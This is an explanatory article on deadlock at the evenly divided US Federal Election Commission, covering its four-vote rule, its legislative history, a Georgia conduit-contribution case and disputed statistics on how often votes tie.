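# Deadlock at the evenly divided Federal Election Commission

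## How is the Federal Election Commission built, and why was it divided evenly?

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the United States agency that enforces the civil side of federal campaign finance law. That law limits how much people may give to candidates for president and Congress, bans money from some sources, and requires candidates, parties and political groups to report what they raise and spend. Six commissioners run the agency. No more than three may come from one party, so in practice a full commission has two equal blocs, one Republican and one Democratic. Nearly every important step needs four votes, so neither bloc can take one without a vote from the other.

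If the commissioners split three to three, the motion fails. In an enforcement case, such a deadlock usually means that the accused person or group faces no penalty. Critics have complained about deadlocks throughout the agency's history, according to *The Federal Election Commission*, a study by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

### What the agency does

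The FEC administers the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, as amended, and two chapters of the tax code that provide public money for presidential campaigns. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, describes it as the nation's civil campaign finance regulator. The Justice Department handles criminal cases and can bring them even when the FEC cannot act.

Much of the FEC's work is disclosure. It publishes the reports that campaigns and political committees file, which came to 5.59 million pages by the end of 1984, according to the agency's report *The First 10 Years* (1985). It also audits committees, including every recipient of public funds, and can order a campaign to repay public money it misspent.

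The FEC also writes regulations and issues advisory opinions, which are written answers to people who ask whether a particular transaction would be legal. The agency has 60 days to respond after receiving a complete request, and the law protects people who follow the answer in good faith.

The FEC also enforces campaign finance law. Anyone who thinks somebody has broken the law may file a complaint. The FEC can investigate, demand documents, take sworn testimony and negotiate a settlement, often with a civil penalty. If the respondent (the person or group accused) will not settle, the agency can sue in federal court. For most violations, no other body can bring a civil case unless a court first finds that the FEC mishandled the complaint, so civil enforcement largely depends on whether the commissioners can agree to start it.

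### Six seats and a chair without a casting vote

Federal law (52 U.S.C. 30106) sets out the commission's structure. The president nominates all six members and the Senate confirms them. Each member serves a single six-year term, and two terms expire every other April. Members whose terms have ended may stay until their successors take office, and many have stayed for years.

The cap on party membership forbids a fourth member from the same party, but it does not reserve three seats for Democrats and three for Republicans. Steven Walther, who joined the commission in the 2000s, called himself an independent. Garrett notes that Walther often voted with the Democrats, so the commission still usually worked as two groups of three.

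Each year the commissioners elect a chair and a vice chair, who must come from different parties. A commissioner may serve as chair only once per term. The statute gives the chair no extra vote to break a tie. Karl Sandstrom, a Democratic commissioner from 1998 to 2002, said in Rachel Premack's *FEC takes shape under Hays’ watchful eyes* that the chair differs from the other members only in scheduling the meetings. He contrasted this with other federal commissions, almost all of which have an odd number of members and a strong chair.

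### What takes four votes

By statute, the commission generally decides by a majority vote of its members, who may not delegate their votes. The four-vote rule is an exception that covers most of what outsiders care about. The U.S. Code lists the agency's powers in nine numbered paragraphs, and the commission needs four votes to use those in the last four or to take any action under the public funding chapters.

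| Needs four votes | Needs only a majority |
|---|---|
| Starting or appealing a civil lawsuit to enforce the law | Electing the chair and vice chair |
| Defending a suit by a complainant over how the FEC handled a complaint | Appointing the staff director and the general counsel |
| Issuing an advisory opinion | Approving the pay of other senior staff |
| Making, changing or repealing regulations and official forms | Adopting the commission's own internal procedures |
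| Conducting investigations and hearings, and reporting apparent violations to law enforcement | Other decisions that the statute does not single out |
| Any action under the chapters on public funding of presidential campaigns | |

A separate section on enforcement also requires four votes for the finding that opens an investigation, and the commissioners need the same number at each later stage of a case.

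With all six seats filled, the two columns come to nearly the same thing. A majority of six is four, and a three-to-three vote fails under either rule. The difference appears when seats are empty. Suppose that five commissioners are serving, three from one party and two from the other. A majority of five is three, so under the general rule the larger bloc could open investigations of its opponents alone. The four-vote rule prevents this, because the number stays at four however many members are serving and no party may hold more than three seats. The price is that every vacancy makes agreement harder: a commission of four can use its main powers only by unanimous vote, and a commission of three cannot use them at all. (Only two commissioners were in office in December 2025.)

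So the even split and the four-vote rule are separate devices. They also entered the law at different times, two years apart.

### Where the even number came from

Before the 1970s, the United States barely enforced its campaign finance laws. Congress had banned corporate contributions in 1907 and added limits and disclosure rules over the following decades. Candidates largely ignored these laws, and the Federal Election Commission has attributed this to the lack of an institution to administer them.

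The 1971 act required fuller disclosure but left supervision to the Clerk of the House, the Secretary of the Senate and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. The Clerk and the Secretary worked for the people whose reports they checked. After the 1972 elections they referred about 7,000 cases to the Justice Department, and the Comptroller General referred about 100 more, but few reached a court.

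Some members of Congress had wanted an independent commission from the start, and their early plans mostly had an odd number of seats. Premack, who worked from the floor debates and the papers of Representative Wayne Hays, found only one discussion between 1971 and 1974 of whether the number should be odd or even, on August 3, 1971. Senator James Pearson, a Republican, had proposed five members. Senator John Pastore, a Democrat, suggested six, saying that "it is usually good to have an even split" and that this would remove suspicion. Pastore was not worried about indecision, because he thought commissioners of sufficient caliber would report any abuses they found. Pearson, who cared most about getting a commission at all, replied that commissions normally need an odd number to decide things, but accepted six "to accentuate the bipartisan nature" of this one.

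Pearson did not get a commission that year. The Senate passed a bill to create one with five members, but the House, where Hays chaired the committee in charge, refused to have one.

The politics changed with Watergate, the scandal that began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972, exposed illegal fundraising by President Richard Nixon's reelection campaign, and ended with Nixon's resignation in August 1974. In negotiations that year, the Senate committee proposed a commission with seven voting members. Hays countered with an evenly divided board of four under close congressional control. Representatives Bill Frenzel, a Republican, and Dante Fascell, a Democrat, then offered an amendment for a commission of six, which became the final number.

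Former officials of the agency disagree about why it was divided evenly. Jack Murphy, its first general counsel, told Premack that Hays could not stop the commission and so set out to "emasculate it" with a bipartisan structure that would neutralize it on any difficult issue. Darryl Wold, a former commissioner, said that Congress wanted to keep either party from dominating an agency that regulates elections. He said that most agencies follow the sitting president's agenda and that Congress deliberately avoided that here.

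The theory that somebody designed the commission to deadlock rests mainly on recollections from forty years later. Hays clearly disliked the idea of an outside regulator, and the board of four shows that an even number was acceptable to him. But the six-member plan came from Frenzel and Fascell, who were fighting him for a more independent agency, and the only recorded argument for an even number, Pastore's, was about trust.

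### The first commission and its fall

*Public Law 93-443* (1974) divided the appointments between Congress and the White House. The president pro tempore of the Senate (its senior presiding officer) appointed two commissioners on the recommendations of the Senate's majority and minority leaders. The Speaker of the House appointed two on the recommendations of the House party leaders, and the president appointed the last two. The members of each pair had to belong to different parties, and both houses had to confirm all six. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate also sat on the commission but had no vote. The commission made all decisions by majority vote of its members, without the later four-vote rule.

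President Gerald Ford signed the act on October 15, 1974, and the first commissioners took office the following April. James Buckley, a senator from New York, and Eugene McCarthy, a former senator from Minnesota, challenged almost the whole law in court, and the Supreme Court ruled on January 30, 1976.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* is famous for upholding limits on contributions and striking down most limits on spending, but the important part for the commission was its ruling on appointments. The Constitution's Appointments Clause provides that the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent. The FEC made rules and sued people to enforce federal law, which is work for such officers, yet leaders of Congress had appointed four of its six voting members. The Court held that a commission chosen this way could not exercise those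 powers. It delayed the ruling's effect to give Congress time to respond, but the delay ran out, and from March 22, 1976, in the middle of a presidential primary season, the FEC could not enforce the law.

### The four-vote rule of 1976

The Republican minority on Hays's committee complained that only the first two pages of the 58-page bill dealt with reconstituting the commission. The majority used the rest to rewrite much of the campaign finance law, and added the four-vote rule there. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the rule dates to the act of May 11, 1976, which also gave the president all six appointments and limited each party to three members.

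In *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the Committee on House Administration argued that because election campaigns are the central expression of the country's democratic ideal, the enforcement system must not "provide room for partisan misuse" or let the agency stray from what Congress had meant. The commissioners also needed independence. The committee saw the four-vote rule as a way to reconcile these aims. Congress would have no continuing voice in individual enforcement actions, and requiring four votes out of six would help ensure that each action was "the product of a mature and considered judgment." Together with mandatory attempts at settlement, the rule would also screen out flimsy complaints before they reached a court.

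The committee did not say who might misuse the agency, or against whom. Presumably it feared that the party in power would use the agency against its opponents, which is how Wold and other defenders of the design have since explained it. The circumstances support this reading. Nixon had left office less than two years earlier, Republicans held the White House, and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. Once the president appointed all six commissioners, a commission with an ordinary partisan majority could have put investigations of congressional Democrats in the hands of a Republican president's appointees.

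But the members of Congress who wrote the rule were also the people whom the FEC would investigate, and the same bill gave them some protection from the agency. Either house could veto its regulations, and the commission could not look into campaign work by a member's staff without first consulting the member. Frenzel, by now furious, wrote in dissent that "the foxes are back in charge of the chicken coop" and listed seven ways in which the bill stripped the commission of its independence, but he did not include the four-vote rule. Even the bill's sharpest critic on the committee apparently saw nothing sinister in the rule, or at least was more worried about other provisions.

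Later changes did not alter the core of the design. An amendment that took effect in January 1980 removed a separate item on compliance guidelines from the list of actions that need four votes. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the two nonvoting congressional officers could not sit on the commission. The statute still lists them, but nobody has filled their places since. A 1997 law ended reappointment for future commissioners.

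### Who chooses the names

The 1974 act gave party leaders a formal role in filling four of the six seats. The 1976 act removed that role, and the president may now legally nominate anyone whose appointment would not exceed the party cap. In practice, the leaders kept much of their influence. By custom, each party's Senate leader suggests names for that party's seats, and the president sends them to the Senate for confirmation. Presidents therefore often nominate commissioners chosen by the other party.

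The arrangement is informal, and Garrett calls the documentation sparse, citing one clear case. In December 2005, Harry Reid, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, thanked President George W. Bush, a Republican, for acting on "my two recommendations." Reid also recommended Walther. The law does not require a president to follow the custom or to fill a vacancy promptly.

The custom of letting the opposition choose its own commissioners protects the minority party more than the statute alone does. A president bound only by the cap could fill the other three seats with pliable independents, or with nominal members of the opposing party who would supply the fourth vote whenever it was needed. But the custom also means that commissioners typically owe their seats to politicians whose campaigns the FEC regulates. The Democracy 21 Education Fund's *No Bark, No Bite, No Point*, which called for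 closing the FEC and starting again, counted the politicization of appointments among the main reasons for the agency's failure. Most commissioners have been congressional staffers, political professionals or election lawyers, and they arrive knowing their party's position on the questions that will divide them.

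## How does a three–three vote end a case?

When each bloc keeps to its position on a complaint, the vote is three to three and the case stalls. The commission needs four votes to take any step toward a penalty or to dismiss the complaint, so the case stays pending until four commissioners agree to close the file.

### From the complaint to the first vote

A complaint to the FEC must be in writing, notarized and sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency can also start a case itself when its reviewers or auditors notice a problem, another agency refers one, or a campaign reports its own mistake. The FEC calls each of these cases a matter under review. Late reports and other simple problems usually go to two quicker programs, so the matters under review include the most complex and controversial cases, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

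The staff have five days to notify the respondent, who then has 15 days to argue in writing that the commission should take no action. The law forbids the agency to discuss the case until it is over, so that campaigns cannot use pending complaints against opponents, but many campaigns announce their complaints anyway.

Lawyers in the agency's Office of General Counsel then study the complaint and the response, apply the law to the alleged facts and recommend in a report what the commission should do. According to the *Federal Election Commission's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief, the commissioners generally discuss the report in a closed meeting if any of them objects to it, or if fewer than four vote the same way on it by a deadline.

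The commissioners need four votes to find "reason to believe" that the respondent has broken the law or is about to. This finding means that there are sufficient grounds for an investigation or, where the violation is already clear, settlement negotiations. It does not mean that the commission thinks the respondent is guilty.

Until 2024 the commissioners had at least seven ways to dispose of a case at the first stage of enforcement. They could find reason to believe, find no reason to believe, dismiss the allegation, dismiss it as a matter of prosecutorial discretion (an agency's freedom to decline a case over cost, priorities or weak evidence), dismiss it with an admonishment, dismiss it with a cautionary letter, or simply close the file. The FEC's *Statement of Policy* (2024) reduced these options to finding reason to believe or dismissing. The commission said it had meant the older distinctions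 to help the public, but they had caused confusion and unnecessary work.

The new policy took effect on April 19, 2024. It simplified the choice but did nothing about ties, since three votes are not enough for either option. It also made "dismiss" cover very different judgments. The commission may now dismiss a complaint because the respondent has disproved it, because it is too vague to investigate, or because the violation is real but too small to pursue.

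### What has to happen before a penalty

A finding of reason to believe is only the first of several votes.

| Step | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Complaint, response and general counsel's report | None |
| Finding reason to believe | Four |
| Approving the investigation plan (since November 2023) | Four |
| Finding probable cause to believe | Four |
| Accepting a settlement | Four |
| Filing a lawsuit | Four |
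| Closing the file | Four |

The newest vote is on the investigation plan, which the commissioners added on November 2, 2023, when they adopted an internal rule known as Directive 74. The staff must submit a full plan within two weeks of receiving the respondent's answer to the finding, according to the FEC's *Commission approves directive governing investigative procedures* (2023). The plan lists the witnesses and documents the staff want to consult, the methods they will use and the time they expect to take. To go beyond it, the staff must send the commissioners a revised plan, which is approved unless someone objects, normally within 48 hours. The commissioners use the same kind of ballot for subpoenas, and the recipient usually gets two weeks to cooperate voluntarily before the staff serve one. In January 2025 the commission renewed the directive until June 30, 2027.

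Directive 74 gives each bloc a second chance to stop a case it has already allowed to open. But commissioners who worry about open-ended inquiries may be more willing to find reason to believe if they know they will control what follows.

After the investigation, the general counsel may recommend that the commission find probable cause to believe that the respondent broke the law. The respondent can file a brief in reply, and the commissioners vote again. If four of them find probable cause, the agency must try for at least 30 days (15 shortly before an election) to negotiate a settlement, a process the law calls conciliation. If the talks fail, four commissioners can vote to take the case to a federal court, which considers it afresh.

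The later votes probably affect the earlier stages, because a respondent who expects one bloc to prevent a lawsuit has little reason to accept a large penalty in negotiations. But a tied reason-to-believe vote limits what anyone learns about a case the most, because it comes before the agency has used any of its investigative powers. At that point, the commissioners have only the complaint, the response, public information and their staff's analysis.

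The commission's last vote in a case is to close the file. Since April 2024, that vote has taken effect 30 days after the commission's secretary certifies it. The FEC (2024) changed the procedure after a federal appeals court rejected an explanation that commissioners had published two months after their vote and four days after the complainant had sued. In a tied case, courts treat the commissioners who voted against proceeding as the controlling group, so their reasons count as the agency's. They must publish a statement of reasons, which they can write during the 30 days. The agency then notifies both sides and publishes the documents. According to the FEC, complainants have 60 days from that notice to sue.

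Trainor, Dickerson and Lindenbaum (2025), two Republican commissioners and a Democrat, defended writing the reasons after the vote in *Policy Statement Concerning Enforcement Procedures*. They wrote that members often come to a meeting unsure how they will vote and open to persuasion by their colleagues. An undecided commissioner cannot have an explanation ready beforehand.

### Five million dollars in Georgia

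In February 2023 two Georgia voters, the Reverend David Lewicki and Vladimir Shklovsky, were among those who complained to the FEC about money that outside groups had spent on the state's 2020 Senate elections. The two later went to court, and their *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2024) sets out the allegations.

They alleged that someone gave about $5 million to a new nonprofit called American Coalition for Conservative Policies. The Coalition passed the money to two other nonprofits: Policies, Solutions, and Action for America (Action for America) and RightOn Issues. More than half of it ended up with three super PACs, which are political committees that may raise unlimited sums if they spend them independently of candidates. RightOn Issues itself spent much of the rest on the elections.

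Super PACs must report who gives them money, and federal law forbids making a contribution in another person's name. If the nonprofits were only conduits, the super PACs should have named the original donor. The complainants' evidence was circumstantial but fairly specific. Action for America got all its 2020 funding from the Coalition and began passing it to a political committee within three days. The two groups shared a treasurer and an address, started within weeks of each other, did little besides transfer money, and shut down once the transfers were over.

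The general counsel's staff thought this justified an investigation. In the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, dated May 3, 2024, they wrote that the nonprofits may have served as conduits for $2.795 million in contributions to the super PACs. They recommended finding reason to believe that the unknown donor or donors, Action for America and RightOn Issues had broken the law. They recommended taking no action for now on the other accusations, including a claim that the nonprofits should have registered as political committees.

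On June 25, 2024, a motion to follow the general counsel's advice failed by three votes to three. (The FEC's web page on the lawsuit gives June 24, but its court brief and its letter closing the case both give June 25.) The FEC lists the Democrats, Shana Broussard, Dara Lindenbaum and Ellen Weintraub, as voting for the motion and the Republicans, Sean Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, as voting against. A motion to dismiss the complaint and close the file then also failed three to three, with the Republicans for it and the Democrats against, so the commission had rejected both options in its new policy.

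In *MUR 8110*, a July 1 memo to the other commissioners, Cooksey (2024) proposed only closing the file. *Certification* (Allen, 2024) records that all six commissioners voted for this two days later. The FEC's public record of the case, *MUR #8110*, shows that the failed motion of June 25 began with the words "Dismiss the complaints," which the motion that passed did not contain.

The Democrats voted to close the file on a stalled case, which would at least publish the record and let the complainants go to court. In other cases, Democratic commissioners have refused even to close the file. Although the Democrats here never voted that the complaint deserved dismissal, the result for the respondents was the same. The FEC lists the case against each of them as dismissed, with no penalty.

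The general counsel had recommended taking no action for the moment against one of the super PACs, Georgia Action Fund, but that recommendation was part of the motion that failed. In the formal notice, *MUR 8110 (Georgia Action Fund, et al.)*, Rabinowitz (2024) therefore told the group's lawyer that the commission had lacked the votes either to take no action or to dismiss the complaint, and had closed the file.

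Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor had explained their votes in a statement of reasons on July 29, four days before the file closed. They rejected the staff's view that "reason to believe" is a "very low evidentiary bar." They wanted credible evidence that somebody had directed the transfers, and said that without this requirement the commission would be entertaining conspiracy theories about any group that gives money to another.

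RightOn Issues had received $1.8 million from the Coalition and $1.5 million from Action for America. The three commissioners' main objection was that the available evidence did not establish whether this money had arrived before RightOn Issues made its own contributions to the super PACs. RightOn Issues had also raised more than $2 million from unrelated sources, which suggested to them that it was not a mere conduit.

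Lewicki and Shklovsky answered that only the respondents knew the missing dates, and that the respondents had not supplied them. *Plaintiffs' Combined Reply in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (Lewicki and Shklovsky, 2026) also argued that the order of the transfers was not decisive, because a donor can use a conduit by paying it back afterward. It cited $1 million that went from the Coalition through Action for America to a super PAC within three days.

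The Republican commissioners did not discuss that $1 million, which seems the weakest part of their explanation. They were right that the complaint left gaps, and a regulator of political groups should be careful about opening inquiries on suspicion. But agencies investigate to fill such gaps, and the timing of this transfer was already known.

The two voters sued on August 30, 2024, with the help of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group. On September 30, 2026, the court refused to dismiss their claim that the commissioners had applied the wrong standard for reason to believe. It was still considering the motions on their other claims. Even if the voters win, it may be too late for a penalty, because campaign finance law has a five-year limit on enforcement and the transfers took place in 2020. It is still not known who gave the $5 million.

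### What a tie leaves in place

When a vote at the FEC ties, the motion fails and things stay as they were. This default outcome benefits whichever side did not need the commission to act.

In enforcement cases, an investigation requires four votes, so a tie on whether to investigate favors the respondent. But a tie also defeats a motion to dismiss. When the commissioners tied on dismissing the Georgia complaint, the case stayed open, and for eight days the respondents needed a fourth vote to close it. They got it because the Democrats had little to gain by keeping open a case that nobody could investigate.

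If the commissioners tie on a request for an advisory opinion, the person who asked gets no answer and none of the legal protection that an opinion carries. On October 10, 2024, for instance, the FEC (2024) approved two opinions, including one that allowed a member of Congress to pay some eldercare expenses from campaign funds, but could not get four votes for a third.

A tie on a request for an opinion can still help the person who asked. Lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, described a request about joint fundraising, in which several campaigns or committees raise money together. The Republican commissioners voted for a draft that would have permitted the activity, and the Democrats voted for one that would have effectively ended an existing practice. The lawyers expected campaigns to treat the tie as permission, because it showed that the commission would also lack the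 four votes needed to punish them.

That is a reasonable prediction about the commission as it stood, but it is weaker than legal protection. New commissioners may vote differently before the five-year limit runs out, and a tie does not bind the Justice Department.

A tied vote on a regulation leaves the existing rules in force. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the commission to clarify that the federal ban on fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party covers deceptive campaign ads made with artificial intelligence. In June 2023 the commissioners tied on whether to take up the petition, so the regulation stayed the same, with no official guidance on how it applied to AI.

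Public Citizen submitted a second petition, and this time the commission asked for public comments. In September 2024 the FEC announced that it would not start a rulemaking. It instead approved an interpretive rule, which explains how the agency reads an existing provision without changing its text. Under this rule, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses, including AI.

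The regulation's wording was therefore the same after both the 2023 tie and the 2024 agreement. But the agreement gave campaigns an interpretation supported by both parties, which a tie would not have done.

A tied vote on a new regulation matters less when an existing rule already covers the problem. When no rule does, the tie favors whoever benefits from the gap. Commissioners who support the regulation then need at least one vote from the other side, while opponents can block it without persuading anyone.

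### How much of this comes from the even number?

A simple arithmetic model helps separate the effects of party discipline, the even split and the four-vote rule. It does not estimate how the commission actually votes.

Suppose that six commissioners decide independently and that each has an even chance of favoring enforcement. Of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes, 22 have at least four members in favor and 20 are tied. A motion to enforce therefore passes 34% of the time and ties 31% of the time.

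Suppose that each party's three members always vote together, and that each bloc independently has an even chance of favoring enforcement. Both blocs would favor it a quarter of the time, both would oppose it a quarter of the time, and they would tie the other half. On a five-member board split three to two and deciding by simple majority, the larger bloc would decide every vote. Motions to enforce would pass half the time, and there would be no ties.

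| Model board | Votes needed | Passes | Ties | Majority against, or too few in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent members | 4 | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| Two blocs of three | 4 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Blocs of three and two | 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Blocs of three and two | 4 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

(The first row does not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Party discipline alone raises the share of ties from 31% to 50%. The rules and each commissioner's chance of favoring enforcement are the same in the first two rows, but under party discipline no member will break with the party to supply a fourth vote.

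Because the commission is evenly split, every disagreement between the blocs ends in a tie. Removing one seat would prevent ties, but it would also let the larger party decide every case alone.

The last row shows a board of five that still needs four votes, as the commission does when one seat is empty. Motions would pass only 25% of the time, the same as on the board of six, because a three-to-two vote for enforcement would fail just as a three–three tie does. An odd number of seats therefore makes enforcement easier only if the threshold also comes down. When the parties are disciplined, the outcome depends mainly on whether one party can act without the other.

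The default rule that a tie ends the case matters at least as much as any of these. In the model, if three votes were enough to open an investigation on the evenly divided board, 75% of cases would go forward instead of 25%, with no change in how the commissioners vote.

Even odds are unrealistic because both blocs read the same general counsel's report and should agree on many clear cases. If each bloc always votes together, the share of cases that tie equals the share on which the blocs disagree. If they agreed on nine cases out of ten, only 10% would tie under the same rules.

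Slightly weaker discipline can also make a difference. Suppose three commissioners firmly favor an investigation and the other three are inclined to oppose it, but each opponent independently votes for it one time in ten. The chance that all three vote against it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In the other 27% of cases, at least one votes in favor and the investigation goes ahead.

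## How often does the commission deadlock?

Until 2007 the commissioners rarely tied on enforcement. Ties have been far more common since then, but the rate depends on what one counts. In official data on nearly the same set of cases from 2019 to 2023, deadlock rates range from 10% to 69%.

### The counts since 2003

The longest series of yearly deadlock counts comes from the consumer group Public Citizen. Its paper *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Holman and Winchester, counts split votes on enforcement for every year from 2003 to 2019.

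The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) counted deadlocked cases instead of individual votes from July 2008 to June 2009, the first year after most of the commissioners changed. A case counted as deadlocked if a failed vote kept the commissioners from agreeing on how to proceed. This included 2–2 and 3–2 votes when a commissioner was absent or recused.

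Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, had her office review the voting records of cases closed from 2006 to 2016. *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel 2017) leaves out votes to close the file and uses three measures: the share of the remaining votes that tied, the share of cases with at least one tie, and the share of cases that closed because of a tie.

The House committee that oversees the FEC asked for official figures in April 2019. The commission's reply in May, *Committee on House Administration April 2019 Questions* (2019), includes separate lists of cases with at least one split vote and cases with only split votes. The FEC applied the same two tests to 471 later cases in its *Responses to Supplemental Questions from the Minority Members* (2023). The commissioners had discussed all of these cases in closed meetings after April 1, 2019, and had closed them by September 11, 2023.

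| Source | Period | What it counted | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holman and Winchester | 2004–2007 | Enforcement votes | 1.2% (30 of 2,598) |
| Holman and Winchester | 2008–2011 | Enforcement votes | 13.4% (98 of 731) |
| Holman and Winchester | 2012–2015 | Enforcement votes | 18.3% (134 of 733) |
| Holman and Winchester | 2016–2019 | Enforcement votes | 29.1% (394 of 1,356) |
| Congressional Research Service | July 2008–June 2009 | Closed cases | 13.1% (24 of 183) |
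| Ravel | 2006 and 2016 | Substantive votes in closed cases | 2.9%, then 30% |
| Ravel | 2006 and 2016 | Closed cases with at least one tie | 4.2%, then 37.5% |
| Ravel | 2006 and 2016 | Cases that closed because of a tie | 0%, then 12.5% |
| FEC | April 2019–September 2023 | Discussed cases with at least one tie | 63% (298 of 471) |
| FEC | April 2019–September 2023 | Discussed cases with only ties | 14% (65 of 471) |

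Public Citizen's percentage jumped after 2007 because ties roughly tripled and the number of enforcement votes fell by more than two thirds. If the commission had kept voting as often as before, the 98 ties of 2008 to 2011 would have been less than 4% of the total. Some of the fall in votes came from the roughly six months when the commission had no quorum, before new members arrived in 2008. But even in 2010 it held only 139 enforcement votes, compared with 612 in 2007. After 2011 the percentage rose mostly because ties quadrupled by 2016–2019, while the number of votes less than doubled.

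The Washington Times (2012) reported much the same change, from 1% of 2,600 votes to more than 13% of 760. Roll Call's *FEC Far From an Irretrievable Disaster* (2008), a reply to a critic of the commission, put split votes at less than 1% of enforcement cases. That figure was about right for votes in the preceding years, but not for cases if Ravel's 4.2% is correct. The article appeared in mid-June, about two weeks before the new commissioners took office.

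Ties were never as rare on other kinds of votes. According to Public Citizen's yearly figures, the commissioners split on 13% of votes on advisory opinions from 2003 to 2007 and on 27% from 2008 to 2019. The share of split votes rose from 14% to 22% on regulations and from 2% to 22% on audits, but there were few of these votes each year, with just three on audits in 2019.

According to the official figures, 68% of the cases that the commissioners discussed in 2021 had at least one tie, and 14% had only ties. Those shares fell to 59% and 13% in 2022, and to 48% and 5% in the first eight months of 2023. The 2019 rates were higher, at 85% and 24%, but they are hard to compare with the rest. Only four commissioners were serving early that year (Moore 2025, *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*), so a single dissent was enough to produce a split vote.

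The decline after 2021 may be real, but part of it could come from how the FEC counts cases. The agency includes only closed cases, because the law keeps pending ones confidential. A tied case that one bloc refuses to close is therefore left out of the count, and the most contentious cases of 2023 were probably the most likely to still be open when the agency did its count.

No official total of tie votes covers the period after September 2023. The FEC's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) covered cases closed through 2024 and listed the commissioners' votes in many of them, but did not total the ties. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the commission in 2024, said it was "not structurally deadlocked and ineffective," according to the law firm Covington's *FEC Year in Review 2024* (2025).

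### How one docket gives many rates

At least four deadlock rates have circulated for 2014 alone, and all four could be correct because each is a share of a different set of votes or cases. The Institute for Free Speech's *Delusions about "Dysfunction"* (2015), a defense of the commission, reported agreement on 93% of all votes, which leaves 7%. It also reported ties on 14% of substantive votes. Public Citizen's figure for enforcement votes was 11.4%, and Ravel cites a later Congressional Research Service count in which the commissioners deadlocked on 24.4% of closed enforcement cases.

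An invented example shows how. Suppose that the commission closes 20 enforcement cases in a year. Ten are simple, and the commissioners decide each by written ballot in one unanimous vote. They discuss the other ten at meetings:

- In two cases they agree at once.
- In six they tie on the general counsel's full recommendation, then agree on something narrower.
- In two they tie on whether to investigate and tie again on whether to dismiss.

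The commissioners then vote unanimously to close the file in each of these ten cases. They also vote unanimously 62 times during the year on minutes, staff appointments and fines for late reports. This brings the year's total to 100 votes, ten of which are ties.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ties among all votes | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Ties among substantive votes on enforcement cases | 10 of 28 | 36% |
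| Discussed cases with at least one tie | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| All cases with at least one tie | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Discussed cases with only ties, apart from closing the file | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| All cases with only ties, apart from closing the file | 2 of 20 | 10% |

A defender of this commission could truthfully report a deadlock rate of 10%, and a critic could truthfully report 80%.

Vote counts can also mislead because commissioners can bring the same motion again. In five complaints about companies that allegedly hid the source of contributions to super PACs, Ravel and two colleagues moved more than ten times over nearly four years to open an investigation, and every motion failed. A vote count would record each failure separately, although the dispute hardly changed.

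Counting routine votes lowers the deadlock rate. In September 2016 the three Republican commissioners told NBC News that the commission had reached bipartisan agreement on 86% of that year's 394 votes. Ravel objected that these included 20 approvals of minutes, dozens of personnel decisions and more than 50 uncontroversial fines for late or missing reports.

The objection is fair, but it explains only part of the difference between the two figures. The commissioners' figure implies about 55 votes without agreement. Leaving out 70 votes on minutes and fines raises the rate from 14% to 17%, and leaving out another 60 on personnel would raise it to about 21%, still well below Ravel's 30%. Much of the remaining gap is presumably because Ravel counted only enforcement cases closed in 2016.

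The sharpest dispute has been over the official figures. The FEC's first count, reported in June 2023, covered 451 cases, of which 64% had at least one tie and 14% had only ties. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor objected in *Supplemental Responses* that both percentages overstated the problem. They pointed out that commissioners often make proposals they expect to lose, to test support or to put a first preference on record. The commissioners may then agree on the outcome, but the case is still counted as having a tie.

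They also objected to leaving out cases that never reached a meeting. The commissioners had decided 168 more cases by ballot, each with at least four votes on the same side. Cases normally go to a meeting because commissioners disagree, so the discussed cases are bound to show more division than the rest. Including the 168 lowers the two rates to 46.7% and 10.3%.

The House committee counted any vote without four in favor as a deadlock, even a motion that lost two to four. That definition would have raised these rates, the first of them to 69%, but it makes little sense as a measure of indecision. Cooksey and colleagues cited a case against Pingree for Congress in which a motion to dismiss failed one to five. The commissioners then pursued the case unanimously until the campaign admitted violations and paid a substantial penalty.

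So the share of cases with at least one tie is a poor measure of how often the commission fails to act, and the share with only ties misses some failures. Ravel describes a complaint against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit that ran political advertisements in 2010. The commissioners tied on whether the group should have registered as a political committee, but agreed unanimously to investigate whether it had failed to report its spending. The investigation found that the group had spent at least 85% of its money that year, about $4.77 million, on advertisements. The commissioners then tied again on registration, tied on whether to negotiate a settlement, and closed the case with no penalty. Because of the one unanimous vote, the case would not count as one with only ties.

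Ravel's third measure, the share of cases that closed because of a tie, is the most relevant to complainants and respondents. It was 12.5% in 2016. Official data suggest that ties settled at least 10% of all cases from 2019 to 2023. The true share is probably higher because some cases in which commissioners agreed on one or two votes also ended in a tie, but the totals do not show how many.

### Are the tied cases the important ones?

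These rates all weight each vote or case equally. Moore argues that Ravel's 30% understates the problem because the ties included the most important matters before the commission. One was a complaint alleging $781 million in violations, which a Democratic commissioner called the largest potential amount in the agency's history.

The Congressional Research Service, which had no stake in the argument, also found that the ties of 2008–09 often reflected unsettled positions on major policy questions, such as when a group must register as a political committee. All 24 tied cases split along party lines, with Democrats voting for more enforcement each time. None of the 162 late-filing fines or 62 cases in the agency's dispute resolution program deadlocked. Including them would lower the 2008–09 deadlock rate from 13.1% to 5.9%, but only by adding simpler cases.

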